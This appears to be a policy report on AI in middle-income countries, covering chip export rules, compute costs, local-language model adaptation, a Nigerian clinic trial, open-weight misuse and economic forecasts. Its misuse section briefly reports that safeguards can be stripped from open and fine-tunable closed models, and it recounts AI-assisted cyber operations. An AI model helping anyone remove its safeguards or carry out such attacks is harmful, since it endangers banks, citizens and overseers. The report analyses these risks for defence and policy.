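The United States has required licences for sales of its most powerful AI chips to China since October 2022. In October 2023 it extended the requirement to more than 40 other countries to stop buyers there from passing chips on to China. The list included Viet Nam and Kazakhstan but not Brazil, India, Kenya or Mexico.

In January 2025 the Biden administration published a much broader rule that would have capped chip exports to most countries, including those four. The caps would have mattered little to a ministry buying two graphics cards. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, which left India and Brazil without a national cap. Governments planning large data centres still face a risk, because Washington can change the terms faster than anyone can build one.

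Smuggling can also bring new restrictions to the countries that chips pass through. Gomes cites a case in which American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of NVIDIA chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Malaysia began requiring permits for the export and transit of advanced American AI chips in July 2025.

Other chip suppliers offer some protection. vLLM has instructions for running Kimi K3 on AMD's chips, and a version of the model exists for Huawei's Ascend chips. AMD is also American, so the same export rules apply to it. Huawei's chips would free a buyer from US export rules, but the buyer would still depend on a foreign supplier.

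### Power and currency

Electricity is a small part of the cost of running one server. An eight-chip server of the newest type rents for $44 an hour and draws about 14 kilowatts, which costs about $2 an hour at $0.15 per kilowatt-hour. Even power from a diesel generator, at $0.40 per kilowatt-hour, would cost less than $6 an hour. A server without backup power that loses electricity for four hours a day produces a sixth fewer tokens, which raises the cost of each token by 20%, so a generator is usually worth having.

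Large data centres use about 1% of the world's electricity but 20% of Ireland's, according to Brookings, and in Brazil they compete with farms for water. CSIS notes that hosting them in countries with weak grids means investing in power stations and transmission lines as well as servers. Brazil is better placed than most because renewable sources provide 88% of its electricity. But limited power mainly constrains countries that want to host AI for others or train large models.

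Owning a server limits the risk of paying for AI in dollars, because a later fall in the peso doesn't change what the plant has already paid. But the plant needs the money at the start, and borrowing costs more in many middle-income countries. A $60,000 server repaid over three years costs about $1,800 a month at 5% interest and $2,080 at 15%. That 16% difference is much smaller than the effect of leaving the server idle.

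### Public computing schemes

Governments can lower these costs by buying chips in bulk and renting them out cheaply. India has the best-known scheme in a middle-income country. Brookings describes a public pool of about 18,000 GPUs, with the government controlling price and access. By the end of 2025, the Indian government reported more than 38,000, at a subsidised price of 65 rupees (just over 70 US cents) an hour. The pool includes several types of chip, so the price isn't directly comparable with the $2.74 for an H100.

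Most of the value of such a scheme goes to users who train models. Sarvam AI's 4,000 chips for six months amount to 17.5 million chip-hours, worth about $48 million at October's H100 price. That would cover a year of hosted-model fees for more than 10,000 chatbots like the health ministry's. Sarvam's subsidy also trained engineers, so it wasn't necessarily a mistake, but a government that mainly wants more firms to use AI would get further with credits for hosted open models than with chips.

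South Africa's Centre for High Performance Computing is a publicly owned facility that serves researchers and institutions across southern Africa. CSIS estimates that pooling resources in regional centres can cut costs by up to half. In *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, a United Nations University study funded by the Asian Development Bank, Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues (2026) recommend public computing for fine-tuning and running models as well as for developing them.

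### Will falling prices solve the problem?

Optimists can reply that all these costs are temporary. Gomes cites estimates that the price of reaching a given score on a test of AI ability falls 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the score, and about 40-fold a year for middling scores. Hardware gets about 30% cheaper each year, and software improves even faster. In SemiAnalysis' *Agentic inference costs*, running one DeepSeek model on B300 chips cost 56% less than in a test from early October. If prices fell fortyfold, the ministry's chatbot would cost under $10 a month within a year.

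For a fixed task like that one, the reply is right. Gomes objects that cheap answers don't enable a country to train a model and may tie the country more closely to foreign platforms, but neither limitation would make the chatbot more expensive.

The stronger counterargument is that people don't keep doing the same task. At Kimi K3's prices, one of the ministry's answers would cost about $0.009, while the 50-step software repair costs $1.55, about 170 times as much. Moving from chatbots to agents can therefore cancel more than a year of falling prices, especially because agents need better models, which are among the most expensive.

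Demand of this kind is already raising the cost of renting chips. 2ooks' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), which summarises a SemiAnalysis article, reports that one-year rental contracts for an H100 rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in April 2026 because of coding agents, open-weight models and systems that run many agents at once. Sarı found that the median rent for the newest group of chips rose from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, though part of that rise comes from more expensive chips joining the listings. Tokens can still get cheaper while rents rise, because newer chips process far more of them per hour. But a firm that rents an old chip for a small workload pays more.

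Agents also cost the same everywhere, but the time they save is worth less where wages are lower. If the software repair saves half an hour, it is worth $25 to an American firm that pays its programmer $50 an hour and $1.50 to a Kenyan firm that pays $3. The repair costs $1.55, so the American firm gains $23.45 and the Kenyan firm loses 5 cents.

Open weights can change that calculation for some jobs. One method is to send each question to a cheap model first and pass it on only if that model's confidence is low. *Confidence-Driven Multi-Scale Model Selection for Cost-Efficient Inference* found that putting an open model with 70 billion weights in front of OpenAI's GPT-4o cut the cost of a test run from $0.93 to $0.36. Another method is to train a small model for a single routine task. At SambaNova's price for a model with 8 billion weights, reading and writing as much text as the 50-step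 repair required would cost about $0.30, well below what half an hour is worth to the Kenyan firm. A small model probably couldn't repair unfamiliar software, but it might learn to check invoices or insurance claims when the steps are the same every time.

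## Skills, languages and locally adapted models

Renting chips to fine-tune a small model can cost less than $100, so computing costs seldom stop a ministry or firm from adapting one. With open weights, they are also allowed to modify it. But a country still needs engineers to do the work, local text to train the model on, and people who can judge whether the result is better.

### An AI adviser in Kano

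*An LLM's Medical Testing Recommendations in a Nigerian Clinic* (2024), by McPeak, Sautmann and colleagues, describes the Nigerian medical AI that recommended too many laboratory tests. Language models learn what doctors usually do from their training texts, most of which come from countries where tests are easy to get.

The same research group then tried to fix the problem by writing better instructions for the model. They piloted the wording at length, partly to steer the model away from excessive testing. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reports how the new instructions performed in two private clinics in the city of Kano in early 2025. A community health worker with a three-year diploma examined each of 660 patients and wrote a care plan, which the worker could revise after the AI commented on it. A physician then examined and treated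 the same patient, and later judged both versions of the plan without knowing which was which. Research staff also offered tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia to find out which patients had them.

The health workers liked the advice and changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. They dropped malaria tests that would have been negative but added urine and anaemia tests that were negative too. The number of cases detected did not rise significantly, and the physicians saw little or no improvement in diagnosis or treatment. The AI made 3.75 recommendations per patient, which were about as likely to move the workers' choice of tests and drugs away from the physician's choice as towards it. Workers followed about a third of the recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at choosing the good ones.

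Better instructions therefore corrected the excess in one disease but not in others. Fine-tuning on the clinics' own records might do more, and an open-weight model would allow that without sending the records abroad, but the trial didn't test fine-tuning. It used OpenAI's o1-mini, a closed model that is now very old (AEA RCT Registry, *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality*).

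The trial also raises a doubt about how researchers evaluate such tools. Academic physicians who read only the written notes preferred the AI-assisted plans, but physicians who had seen the patients mostly didn't. The Penda Health study in Kenya, which found fewer errors, also relied on doctors reading records. A tool can improve the notes without improving the care, though the gain in Kenya may well be real because Penda coached its staff.

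### Languages with little text online

Differences in language, like differences in medical habits, can make a model a poor fit. Researchers call a language *low-resource* when little digital text exists in it, however many people speak it. Hausa, Swahili and Zulu have far more speakers than Finnish or Catalan but far less digital text. The World Bank reports that models score about 45 percentage points lower on average in 16 African languages than in English or French. Dialects can reduce accuracy even in well-documented languages. In one study, replacing a single key word of formal Arabic with its Egyptian equivalent cut a leading model's accuracy from 94% to about 65%.

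*AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries*, a Microsoft study (Misra, Zamir and colleagues, November 2025), tried to measure whether low-resource languages keep people from using AI. It classified countries by their dominant language and compared the share of working-age people who use AI, drawing on Microsoft's usage data for 147 economies. The share was 9.9% in countries with low-resource languages and 21.3% elsewhere.

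Most of those countries are also poorer and worse connected, which would lower the figure in any language. Misra and colleagues therefore used a regression that controls for income per person, access to electricity, internet use and the age of the population, and gives most weight to the comparison countries that most resemble the low-resource ones. They estimated that the share of people using AI would be 12.1%, compared with the actual 10%, if a country kept its income and infrastructure but had a better-documented language. The gap of 2.1 points is about a fifth of current use in these countries but less than a fifth of the original gap of 11.4 points, most of which is associated with income, infrastructure and age.

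Even the 2.1-point estimate is uncertain. The plausible range is 0.4 to 3.8 points, and two of the four methods Misra and colleagues tried could not quite rule out zero. After weighting, the comparison group carries about as much information as 21 countries. The regression doesn't control for schooling or literacy, which could make the language effect look larger than it is. The classification of countries is also rough, which could hide part of the effect. For example, Chad and Benin count as high-resource and Côte d'Ivoire as low-resource, though French is an official language in all three. Other ways of classifying countries gave similar or larger gaps.

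A better model in the local language would bring in some new users, perhaps 2% of working-age people. It could matter more to people who already use AI, but the Microsoft data would not show this benefit because they count a Hausa speaker who gets poor answers the same as a French speaker who gets good ones.

### Adapting a model, step by step

Suppose the health ministry wants its chatbot to answer in a local language with little text online. A machine-learning engineer first chooses a base model by giving several open models the same few hundred questions and comparing the answers. The engineer also counts how many tokens each model needs for the same passage, because models trained mainly on Latin script break other scripts into many small fragments, losing meaning and raising the cost. The ministry also needs a lawyer to read the licence.

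Next the ministry gathers text, such as vaccination leaflets, radio scripts and clinic guidelines. For Latam-GPT, the team used court decisions from Buenos Aires, library records from Peru and school textbooks from Colombia, according to Brookings' *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty*. Much of a ministry's material will be on paper. AI has made digitizing it far cheaper, and the World Bank cites a study in which AI turned large printed tables into data at a fiftieth of the cost of outsourcing, with fewer errors. AI will probably do worse on languages that are scarce in its training data. The work needs a data engineer, an official with the authority to release the documents, and fluent readers who can throw out bad translations.

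The engineer then fine-tunes the model. A few thousand questions and answers can teach it the ministry's style and rules, but not a language. That requires *continued pre-training*, which means training it further on a very large body of new text before the fine-tuning. The main danger is that the model loses old abilities as it gains new ones, which engineers call catastrophic forgetting. Avoiding this is the most specialised job in the process and requires someone who has trained models before.

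Testing comes next, and it needs people who speak the language and know the subject. *Next-Billion AI Index* (Rawat, He and colleagues, 2026) cites interviews with people who deploy AI in poorer countries and found that standard tests missed what mattered locally. Two bilingual nurses could each read 400 of the chatbot's answers in about 20 hours, at three minutes an answer. If they found 20 wrong, the true error rate would probably be between 3% and 7%. But they would have about a two-in-three chance of missing a dangerous mistake that occurs once in a thousand answers, or about ten times a day if the chatbot answers 10,000 questions a day.

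To deploy the chatbot, a systems integrator connects it to the text-message service and protects patients' data. A product manager, who is responsible for whether the service works for its users, decides which questions should go straight to a nurse. The same people have to maintain the chatbot for years afterwards, because guidelines change, users ask about new outbreaks, and better base models appear. The nurses have to test it again after every change.

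Only the first and third steps need an AI specialist. The rest depend on people who know the language, the clinics or the ministry's computer systems.

### Three regional models

Some organisations have done this work for a whole country or region. Three of the best known started from different places.

| Model | Starting point | Languages | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-LION | First versions from scratch, later ones built on other developers' open models | More than ten languages of Southeast Asia | AI Singapore, a national programme |
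| Latam-GPT | Meta's Llama 3.1, with 70 billion weights | Mainly Spanish and Portuguese | Nearly 200 professionals, with a reported budget of $550,000 |
| Sarvam | From scratch, with 30 billion and 105 billion weights | Indian languages | More than 4,000 chips for six months |

Sarvam's $48 million worth of chip time was almost 90 times Latam-GPT's reported budget of $550,000. SpaceDaily, the source for the Latam-GPT figure, reports that most of the money came from the Development Bank of Latin America and CENIA, the Chilean AI centre that led the project. The budget comes to less than $2,800 for each professional involved, so their own institutions presumably paid for most of their time. Even with those salaries added, continuing from someone else's weights was much cheaper than starting from scratch.

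SEA-LION is intended mainly for users in middle-income countries such as Indonesia and Viet Nam, but its team is in high-income Singapore. For those countries, it is more a model shared by a neighbour than a national capability. Sarvam comes closest to a national capability because Indian engineers did all the training.

### What regional training bought

CENIA released Latam-GPT's weights in June 2026 without test scores. *Local Knowledge at a Price* (Araujo, 2026) independently tests the model against Meta's Llama 3.1 and two newer open models less than half its size. The scores below are percentages, and all questions were in Spanish except where the local-knowledge test covers the wider region.

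| Test | Latam-GPT | Llama 3.1 | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latin American food, nature, places and traditions | 39.5 | 37.6 | 31.3 | 27.1 |
| General knowledge and reasoning | 45.8 | 61.5 | 82.9 | 77.8 |
| School mathematics | 78.8 | 88.8 | 90.8 | 86.8 |

Latam-GPT did best on local knowledge, beating Gemma by 8.2 points. Llama 3.1, the model it was built on, already beat Gemma by 6.3 points without special regional training, probably because it is larger and larger models tend to remember more facts. Training on some 230 billion words of regional text therefore added about two correct answers in every hundred. Araujo takes Latam-GPT's result as proof that this text gave the model facts that newer models never saw, but the table supports a weaker claim. CENIA also wrote the local-knowledge test as part of the same project, which may favour its own model.

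In exchange, the model lost nearly 16 points on general reasoning. Forgetting is the most likely cause, though perhaps not the only one. *What LatamGPT Knows (and Doesn't)*, a companion post, explains that the comparison is with Meta's finished assistant. Meta has more money and experience than CENIA for the last stage of training, which may account for some of the lost points.

Newer general models have clearly made Latam-GPT obsolete for general work, and a Chilean firm that wanted a Spanish-speaking assistant would do better with Gemma. It is less certain that they have also caught up with it on local knowledge, because Araujo didn't test the largest current models. One of these, Kimi K3, has 40 times as many weights as Latam-GPT and may well answer questions about Peruvian food better.

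Spanish is a poor test of regional training because general models already handle it well. Regional training has more to offer in languages like Khmer or Lao. The World Bank finds that SEA-LION sometimes outperforms the largest general models in local languages. That lead lasts only until the general models improve, and SEA-LION's team has kept up by moving to newer base models.

Araujo suggests that the text and the tests will stay useful longer than the model. A team can use both with any new model, or let a chatbot look things up in the text. But anyone may use openly published text, including the foreign companies a country wants to depend on less. Some African language projects now release data under licences that leave ownership with the communities who produced it.

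None of this shows that people use the models. bne IntelliNews' *Chile launches Latam-GPT in push for regional AI sovereignty* describes Latam-GPT as a foundation on which governments, universities and companies can build. Any use would therefore show up in their services, and they have had the weights for only six months. PROMPTS in Kenya is further along because it began with a service and adapted a model to fit it. In a randomised trial at 40 health facilities, mothers with access to PROMPTS learned more and sought care more often. The trial measured the whole service, so its results don't isolate the adapted model's contribution.

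### The people who could do the work

Employers' demand for AI skills is rising fast from a low base. Worldwide, online advertisements for jobs that require generative AI skills rose ninefold between 2021 and 2024, according to the World Bank. In the first half of 2025, the share of advertisements that mentioned AI skills was more than five times as large in high-income countries as in middle-income ones. The real gap is probably wider, because online advertisements in poorer countries mostly cover office and technical jobs, where AI skills are most common.

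Low demand for AI skills doesn't prove that a country lacks them. AI-related activity on GitHub, where programmers share code, is only slightly lower in middle-income countries than in high-income ones. India and China must account for much of that activity, so the comparison is weak evidence about skills in Jordan or Guatemala. In India, at least, programmers seem easier to find than local employers who want AI work from them.

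That helps explain India's heavy net loss of leading AI researchers. The American net gain has shrunk, and in 2025 Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates were among the countries with the largest net gains. According to CSIS's *An Open Door*, economic instability in Argentina has driven away some of the best engineers and led to cuts in public science funding, while the president promotes the country as the region's AI powerhouse.

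Emigration does the most harm to projects like Sarvam, which need people who can train large models. A ministry's chatbot needs one or two such people for a few months, and emigrants could do that work from abroad. It also needs bilingual nurses and a systems integrator, who have to be in the country but are much less likely to be recruited by AI companies in California.

### What governments say they lack

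In early 2026 the World Bank asked governments in 129 economies what keeps them from using AI. Of the 57 that answered the core questions, 12 were low-income, 12 lower-middle-income, 16 upper-middle-income and 17 high-income. For internal work such as tax administration and planning, the most common barrier was the quality and availability of data. A shortage of people to design and build AI systems was another major barrier. For public-facing services, governments cited weak connectivity, a lack of digital skills and poor support for local languages.

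Governments that answer a survey about AI are probably more interested in it than those that don't, so the actual situation may be worse. The groups are also small. The World Bank reports that a third of lower-middle-income governments have bought general AI licences for their staff, but this is four countries out of 12. None of the 12 low-income governments had any.

Staff often use AI without official guidance. In a survey of 560 judges and other court workers in 96 countries, 44% had used it in their work, but only 9% had received guidance. Staff learn something from this unofficial use, but it also puts case files on foreign companies' servers. Running a model on the court's own machine would avoid that.

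The World Bank thinks governments often misjudge which staff they lack. They are short of people who can turn a clinic's needs into a specification, check a supplier's claims and notice when a system has stopped working. They rarely need top researchers, whose private-sector salaries they can't match. Rigid pay scales and slow recruitment make even the people they do need hard to hire. Data can be harder to fix than staffing. Two-thirds of experts surveyed in Latin America and the Caribbean said their governments' main record systems were only partly digital.

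### Do coding tools lower the bar?

AI can now write much of the software that adaptation requires, which could make the shortage of engineers matter less. In a British trial, technical staff in the public sector estimated that AI coding assistants saved them 56 minutes a day. In another, more than 20,000 civil servants estimated that a general office assistant saved them 26 minutes a day. The coding trial is evidence that the tools make engineers faster, but not that they let other people do an engineer's job, because the participants could already program.

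Today's coding agents do far more than the assistants in that trial. An ordinary programmer could probably now use one to clean a collection of text, fine-tune a model on it and connect the model to a messaging service, tasks that each used to take a specialist. Coding suits this kind of help because the programmer can run the code to see whether it works. Countries that lose their best AI researchers but keep many competent programmers, as India does, have the most to gain.

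The tools help much less with judging the result. A fine-tuning run can finish without an error message and still make the model worse, and the programmer will find out only by testing it. AI can run standard tests, but its judgments are least reliable in the languages that most need adapted models. A team can't assume that users will catch the mistakes either, since the health workers in Kano could hardly tell the AI's good advice from its bad advice. As the engineering gets easier, the shortage shifts to people who speak the language and know the job. Every health ministry already employs some of them, but a nurse who spends half a week reading a chatbot's answers has less time to see patients.

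## Open weights and misuse in middle-income countries

An engineer can fine-tune an open-weight model for a health ministry without the developer's permission, and a criminal can just as freely fine-tune one to write better scams. The developer may never learn about either. How much this should worry a middle-income country depends on how much open weights add to the harm people can already do with closed models, ordinary software and the internet. Researchers call this added harm the *marginal risk*.

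### The case for concern

A company that runs a closed model can monitor how customers use it, close their accounts and fix a faulty safeguard for everyone at once. The developer of an open-weight model loses that control on release. Nobody can recall the copies, and users can remove the safeguards, such as the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. According to Gomes, the UK's AI Security Institute found that existing methods of making safeguards tamper-proof don't work well enough.

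Csernatoni and Pawlak, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, report that in 2025 groups linked to China used Anthropic's Claude against foreign governments and critical infrastructure, in the first large AI-assisted operation on the public record. Anthropic could detect the operation because the attackers were using its own service, which it monitors. If they had run an open model on their own computers, no AI company would have seen the activity.

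Middle-income countries are also easier to attack, because many of their banks and agencies run old software and employ few security specialists. An attacker on another continent can reach them as easily as a local one. According to World Bank figures reported in the Ghanaian newspaper The New Statesman (*World Bank reports high cyber risks in emerging economies*, 2026), cybersecurity capacity is weak in 77% of the emerging and developing economies whose financial sectors face the highest risks, compared with 12% of high-income countries. The first group includes only the countries at greatest risk, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

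### The case against restricting weights

Gomes replies that restrictions would move the danger instead of reducing it. Safeguards can be removed from closed models too. In one study that Gomes cites, researchers removed safeguards from both an open model and a closed OpenAI model that customers could fine-tune. The attackers of 2025 chose a closed model, although open ones were available.

Gomes also expects people who lose access to turn to unapproved tools, offshore suppliers and smuggled chips, where oversight is weakest. The evidence is indirect. In a 2025 Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% suspected or knew that employees were using public AI tools their organisation had banned, but using a banned public tool is much easier than obtaining a model that no developer has published. Restrictions might still stop unskilled criminals, even if they failed to stop a foreign intelligence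 service.

Restrictions would also take tools away from people who check AI systems. Adan and colleagues note that many rigorous audits require more than querying a model from outside, and that researchers who probe commercial models risk losing access or facing legal threats. With the weights on their own machines, evaluators in Nairobi can study a model's internal workings and repeat a test on exactly the same model a year later.

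Governments outside the United States and China have little influence over which weights developers publish. If Kenya banned open-weight models, its hospitals and banks would stop using them but attackers abroad would not, so Kenya would face almost the same threat with fewer tools. Misuse is therefore a weak reason for a middle-income country to avoid open weights, although it may be a good reason for a developer in Hangzhou or California to withhold a particular model.

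### Fraud and deepfakes

In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company, transferred about $25 million after a video call in which the other participants were deepfakes, AI-made imitations of real colleagues. A fraud like this needs software that copies faces and voices rather than a frontier language model, so restricting the largest open-weight language models would do little to prevent it.

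At the $0.20 per million tokens that SambaNova charged for a small model, writing a million scam messages of 100 tokens each would cost about $20. Sending them as texts at half a US cent each would cost $5,000, so running the model for free would cut the scammer's costs by less than 1%.

Open weights add more to scams that depend on weeks of friendly conversation, because software can replace the staff who typed the replies. The provider of a closed model might notice thousands of similar conversations that all end in a request for money, but no provider monitors a model running on the scammer's own server. Clumsy grammar in Twi or Hausa used to give some foreign scams away, but the regional training that makes a health chatbot fluent in these languages would also make scam messages fluent.

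Losses are rising in some places. Ghana's Cyber Security Authority counted 4,938 incidents and losses of GH¢209.7 million in the first nine months of 2026, compared with 4,604 incidents and GH¢22.5 million in 2025, according to The New Statesman's *Cyberattacks disrupt mobile banking and money services in Ghana* (2026). Incidents rose by only 7%, while the average loss rose from about GH¢4,900 to GH¢42,500. A few very large thefts or better reporting could account for much of the rise in average loss. The figures cover all cyber incidents and don't separate out those that involved AI.

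### Cyberattacks

On 27 November 2026, customers of four Ghanaian banks began reporting trouble with mobile banking and with USSD, the menu system that works on basic phones, and the disruption lasted several days. Ghana's central bank confirmed on 29 November that attackers had targeted several sectors of the economy, including finance, and it capped daily withdrawals from bank accounts and mobile wallets. It found no sign of compromised customer deposits (Graphic Online's *Bank of Ghana confirms cyberattack on banks; temporarily limits daily digital withdrawals*).

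Ghana's central bank called the cyber threat an "agent swarm", according to GhanaWeb's *BoG uncovers 'sophisticated' cyber-attack behind banking disruptions* (2026). The term means many AI agents that divide an attack between them and share what they learn. But the governor used the term in a speech at a bankers' dinner, and the central bank did not confirm that the attackers had used AI, according to The New Statesman's *Cyber attacks paralyze digital services at several Ghanaian banks* (2026). Neither article names a model. The attacks show how exposed a lower-middle-income country's payments are, but they are not evidence about open weights.

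Attacks in Brazil have also caused losses of R$1.5 billion, or about $290 million, according to Martinez (2026) in *Brazil May Cut Off Pix Access for Cyber-Weak Banks*.

Open weights probably still help ordinary criminals most with cyberattacks. An attack on a network takes many steps, each of which a closed provider could detect, and the strongest closed models for this work are not on general sale. GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, can build complete attacks on its own. Criminals without state backing can therefore now use some of the abilities that Anthropic gave only about 50 partner organisations in the spring. No public case has yet shown such a group using an open-weight model to do serious damage that it could not have done without one, though victims can rarely tell which model an attacker used.

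### Political manipulation and state surveillance

Before Indonesia's election in February 2024, a senior figure in the Golkar party shared a video in which an AI imitation of Suharto, the country's late dictator, urged people to vote. The party's supporters could make and publish such a video openly, and no safeguard on a language model would have stopped them.

Covert influence campaigns resemble long scams in that a few people use AI to pose as many. OpenAI reported in May 2024 that it had closed the accounts of five such operations, one of which had posted about India's election, and that none had gained a much larger audience by using its models. This is limited reassurance, because those models were far weaker than today's and a group running its own model would never appear in a company's report. Open weights help these groups avoid detection by AI companies more than they help them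 persuade people. Social media companies can still find networks of fake accounts by how they behave, whichever model wrote the posts.

Surveillance differs because the government itself may be the one misusing the model. Middle-income governments began spying on their critics without open weights. Mexican agencies bought Pegasus, Israeli software that takes over a phone, and researchers later found traces of it on journalists' phones. Such agencies could use only as much material as their staff could read. A model removes much of that limit. At SambaNova's price for a small model, reading 10 million intercepted messages of 50 tokens each would cost about $100 a day.

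A closed provider can forbid misuse by a security agency and may notice it. With open weights, the agency can run the model on its own servers, where no foreign company can see what it does. The local hosting that keeps a clinic's records private also hides the work of a secret police force. Limiting this harm takes domestic courts, auditors and journalists. Where those are weak, advocates of national AI capacity should count the harm as a drawback of their proposals.

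### Biological weapons

The worry with biology is that a model could coach an untrained person through laboratory work that used to require an expert. Hong and colleagues (2026) tested a harmless version of this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 novices to complete a set of tasks in a real laboratory using either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. About 5% of the AI group finished the core tasks, compared with about 7% of the internet-only group, a difference well within what chance could produce.

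Those percentages amount to nine people in total, so the trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the success rate. The AI group also did slightly better on most individual tasks. The participants used models from mid-2025, which today's best open-weight models outperform on general tests. The trial also doesn't show how much AI would help someone who already has laboratory training.

The result is evidence against the idea that a 2025 chatbot could turn a beginner into a competent biologist, because hands-on skill was still the obstacle. It doesn't show that the next open-weight release will be safe. A developer that discovers a dangerous ability in a closed model can block it within hours, but can't do so once the weights are released. Biology is therefore the strongest case for withholding weights, even though the evidence of harm so far is weaker than for fraud. An epidemic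 would also do the most damage in countries with few doctors, wherever it began.

### Who gets the strongest models for defence

Banks and agencies can use AI to find flaws in their own software before attackers do. In the best-known programme, Project Glasswing, Anthropic gives selected organisations access to Mythos Preview. The first 50 or so partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). In June the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will probably need such tools.

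Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* repeats a Financial Times list of 14 of the countries. India is the only middle-income country on it.

Even India has had limited access. In April its payments authority and a few banks were seeking early access to Mythos, according to The Star's *India's central bank in talks with global regulators* (2026). By June fewer than ten Indian organisations had access, and none of the country's large IT services companies were among them (MyInd's *India secures early access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI for critical sectors* (2026)). Those companies maintain software for banks around the world, so leaving them out also affects banks in other countries.

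Indian officials argue that AI for banking, telecoms and critical infrastructure cannot run on foreign-hosted systems, and they want Anthropic's models hosted in India, according to Outlook Business' *India Wants Anthropic's AI Models To Be Hosted Locally Amid Cybersecurity Fears*. Regulation Asia's undated article *India Bars Banks from Using Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Security Fears* reports an outright ban for banks.

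Latin America is further behind. Authorities in seven countries, including Brazil, reported difficulty in getting Mythos and similar trouble with OpenAI's equivalent project, according to *Brasil fica de fora de projetos avançados de OpenAI e Anthropic* (2026), a September article in the Brazilian newspaper Folha.

Countries outside the programme still benefit from it, because many of the partners maintain software used worldwide. When a partner fixes a flaw, a bank in Accra or Bogotá can install the fix for free. But no foreign partner will examine the code that a bank or its local contractor wrote twenty years ago to connect its accounts to a mobile-money service.

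### What open models can do for defenders

Open-weight models suit that neglected local code. A bank can run one on its own machines, which meets the Indian officials' objection to foreign hosting, and no export order can switch it off. Security experts were among those who objected when Washington cut foreigners off from Anthropic's models in June (Poireault, 2026, *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic’s Frontier AI Models*). Old software also tends to contain well-known types of mistake, which a model some months behind the frontier can often recognise.

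How much the lag matters depends on the attacker. Most criminals can't get Mythos either, so a bank that uses the best open model is roughly level with them. A foreign intelligence service may have a better model, which would put the bank months behind. The bank has one lasting advantage over both, because it can read its own source code and they usually have to work from outside.

The model won't help much if nobody acts on what it finds. Anthropic reports that the bottleneck is now checking, disclosing and repairing flaws. A bank with three security staff that receives 400 warnings, many of them false, may be no safer than before. Current models can also write repairs, but someone must test each one, because a faulty repair can stop payments just as an attack can.

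### Measures that would help

Testing before release matters most for open weights, because the developer can't withdraw them once they are published. According to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026), an American order of June 2026 asks developers to let government agencies test models for 30 days before release. The order has no force over Chinese developers, who publish most of the leading open models. Middle-income governments can't impose tests on them either, but those developers want foreign users, so India, Brazil and Indonesia could jointly refuse to buy services built on models whose makers publish no independent safety results. Kenya's work on fraud and phishing tests would be useful here.

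Gomes proposes building controls into chips. These could record large training runs and enforce rules that several governments set together. The controls would not cover chips sold without them, which would stay in use for years, or small models, which run on ordinary computers. One version would also slow or stop a chip when its licence expired, bringing back the risk of a sudden cut-off that open weights remove. Gomes suggests that regional bodies such as the African Union run the checks, but the chipmakers would still be foreign.

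**Faster patching** is less ambitious and probably worth more. When a software company publishes a repair, attackers can study it to learn what was wrong. A customer is then exposed for the difference between two delays:

days exposed = days until the customer installs the repair − days until attackers have a working attack

| Attack ready after | Repair installed after | Days exposed |
|---|---|---|
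| 60 days | 90 days | 30 |
| 5 days | 90 days | 85 |
| 5 days | 10 days | 5 |

The numbers are illustrative, but the World Bank reports that AI is sharply shortening the time attackers need. Taking three months to install security updates, which used to be careless, now puts a bank in danger. The bank can't stop attackers from getting faster, but it can install updates sooner. Some old systems no longer receive updates, so the bank must replace them or disconnect them from the internet.

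**Payment controls** work whichever model a criminal uses. They include delays on large transfers to new recipients, callbacks to a known number, and daily limits. Ghana's central bank required customers who needed to exceed its new limits to go to a branch and prove their identity. Such limits hurt traders who depend on mobile money, so they are better suited to emergencies than to everyday use. The central bank also told banks to install better fraud monitoring (The New Statesman, *Bank of Ghana warns of AI agent swarm cyberattacks on banking services*, 2026).

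Brazil is considering restricting access to Pix, the central bank's instant-payment system, for banks and fintechs with weak security. This would give every institution a strong reason to improve, but it could also push out small firms that serve poorer customers unless the central bank helps them meet the standard.

Countries also need a way to pay when the network fails. Of the 25 central banks in one survey, 92% reported few or no ways to pay offline (Tronco, 2026, *Central banks call a 24-hour payments outage a 'critical or significant' threat*). During the November attacks, the Bank of Ghana suggested USSD as an alternative to banking apps, although customers of four banks had already reported problems with it.

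**Shared incident reporting** lets banks learn from attacks on other banks. During the disruption, GCB Bank and Stanbic told customers that system maintenance was the cause, and Fidelity Bank cited a technical problem. The central bank hasn't said which banks were attacked, so those explanations may have been true. But if a bank does disguise an attack as maintenance, other banks get no warning. India is building a system for banks and regulators to share threat information in real time, and its banking association is writing a common response plan, according to EnterpriseAM. Banks will report honestly only if the regulator keeps the first report confidential and punishes concealment more heavily than the breach.

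## How the economic gains may be shared

How much a middle-income country gains from AI depends on how much of its work AI improves and on who receives the money. Forecasters mostly expect AI to raise incomes in these countries, but to raise them more in rich ones. They disagree about the size of both gains, mainly because they make different guesses about a few inputs.

### How forecasters build a national estimate

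Many forecasts follow a method that the economist Daron Acemoglu pioneered. For each sector of the economy:

productivity gain = gain per task × share of tasks AI can help with × rise in the share of firms using AI

The forecaster then adds up the sectors, weighting each by its share of national output. Economists call the second term *task exposure*. *AI Meets Trade* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to the G20 and to members of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. It sets the gain per task at 30%, based on trials of AI tools. Exposure ranges from 20% of tasks in India to 40% in Luxembourg, and is highest in software, telecoms, media, finance and professional services. These sectors produce 20% to 40% of output in the United States and several European countries, but about 10% in Mexico, Türkiye and Indonesia.

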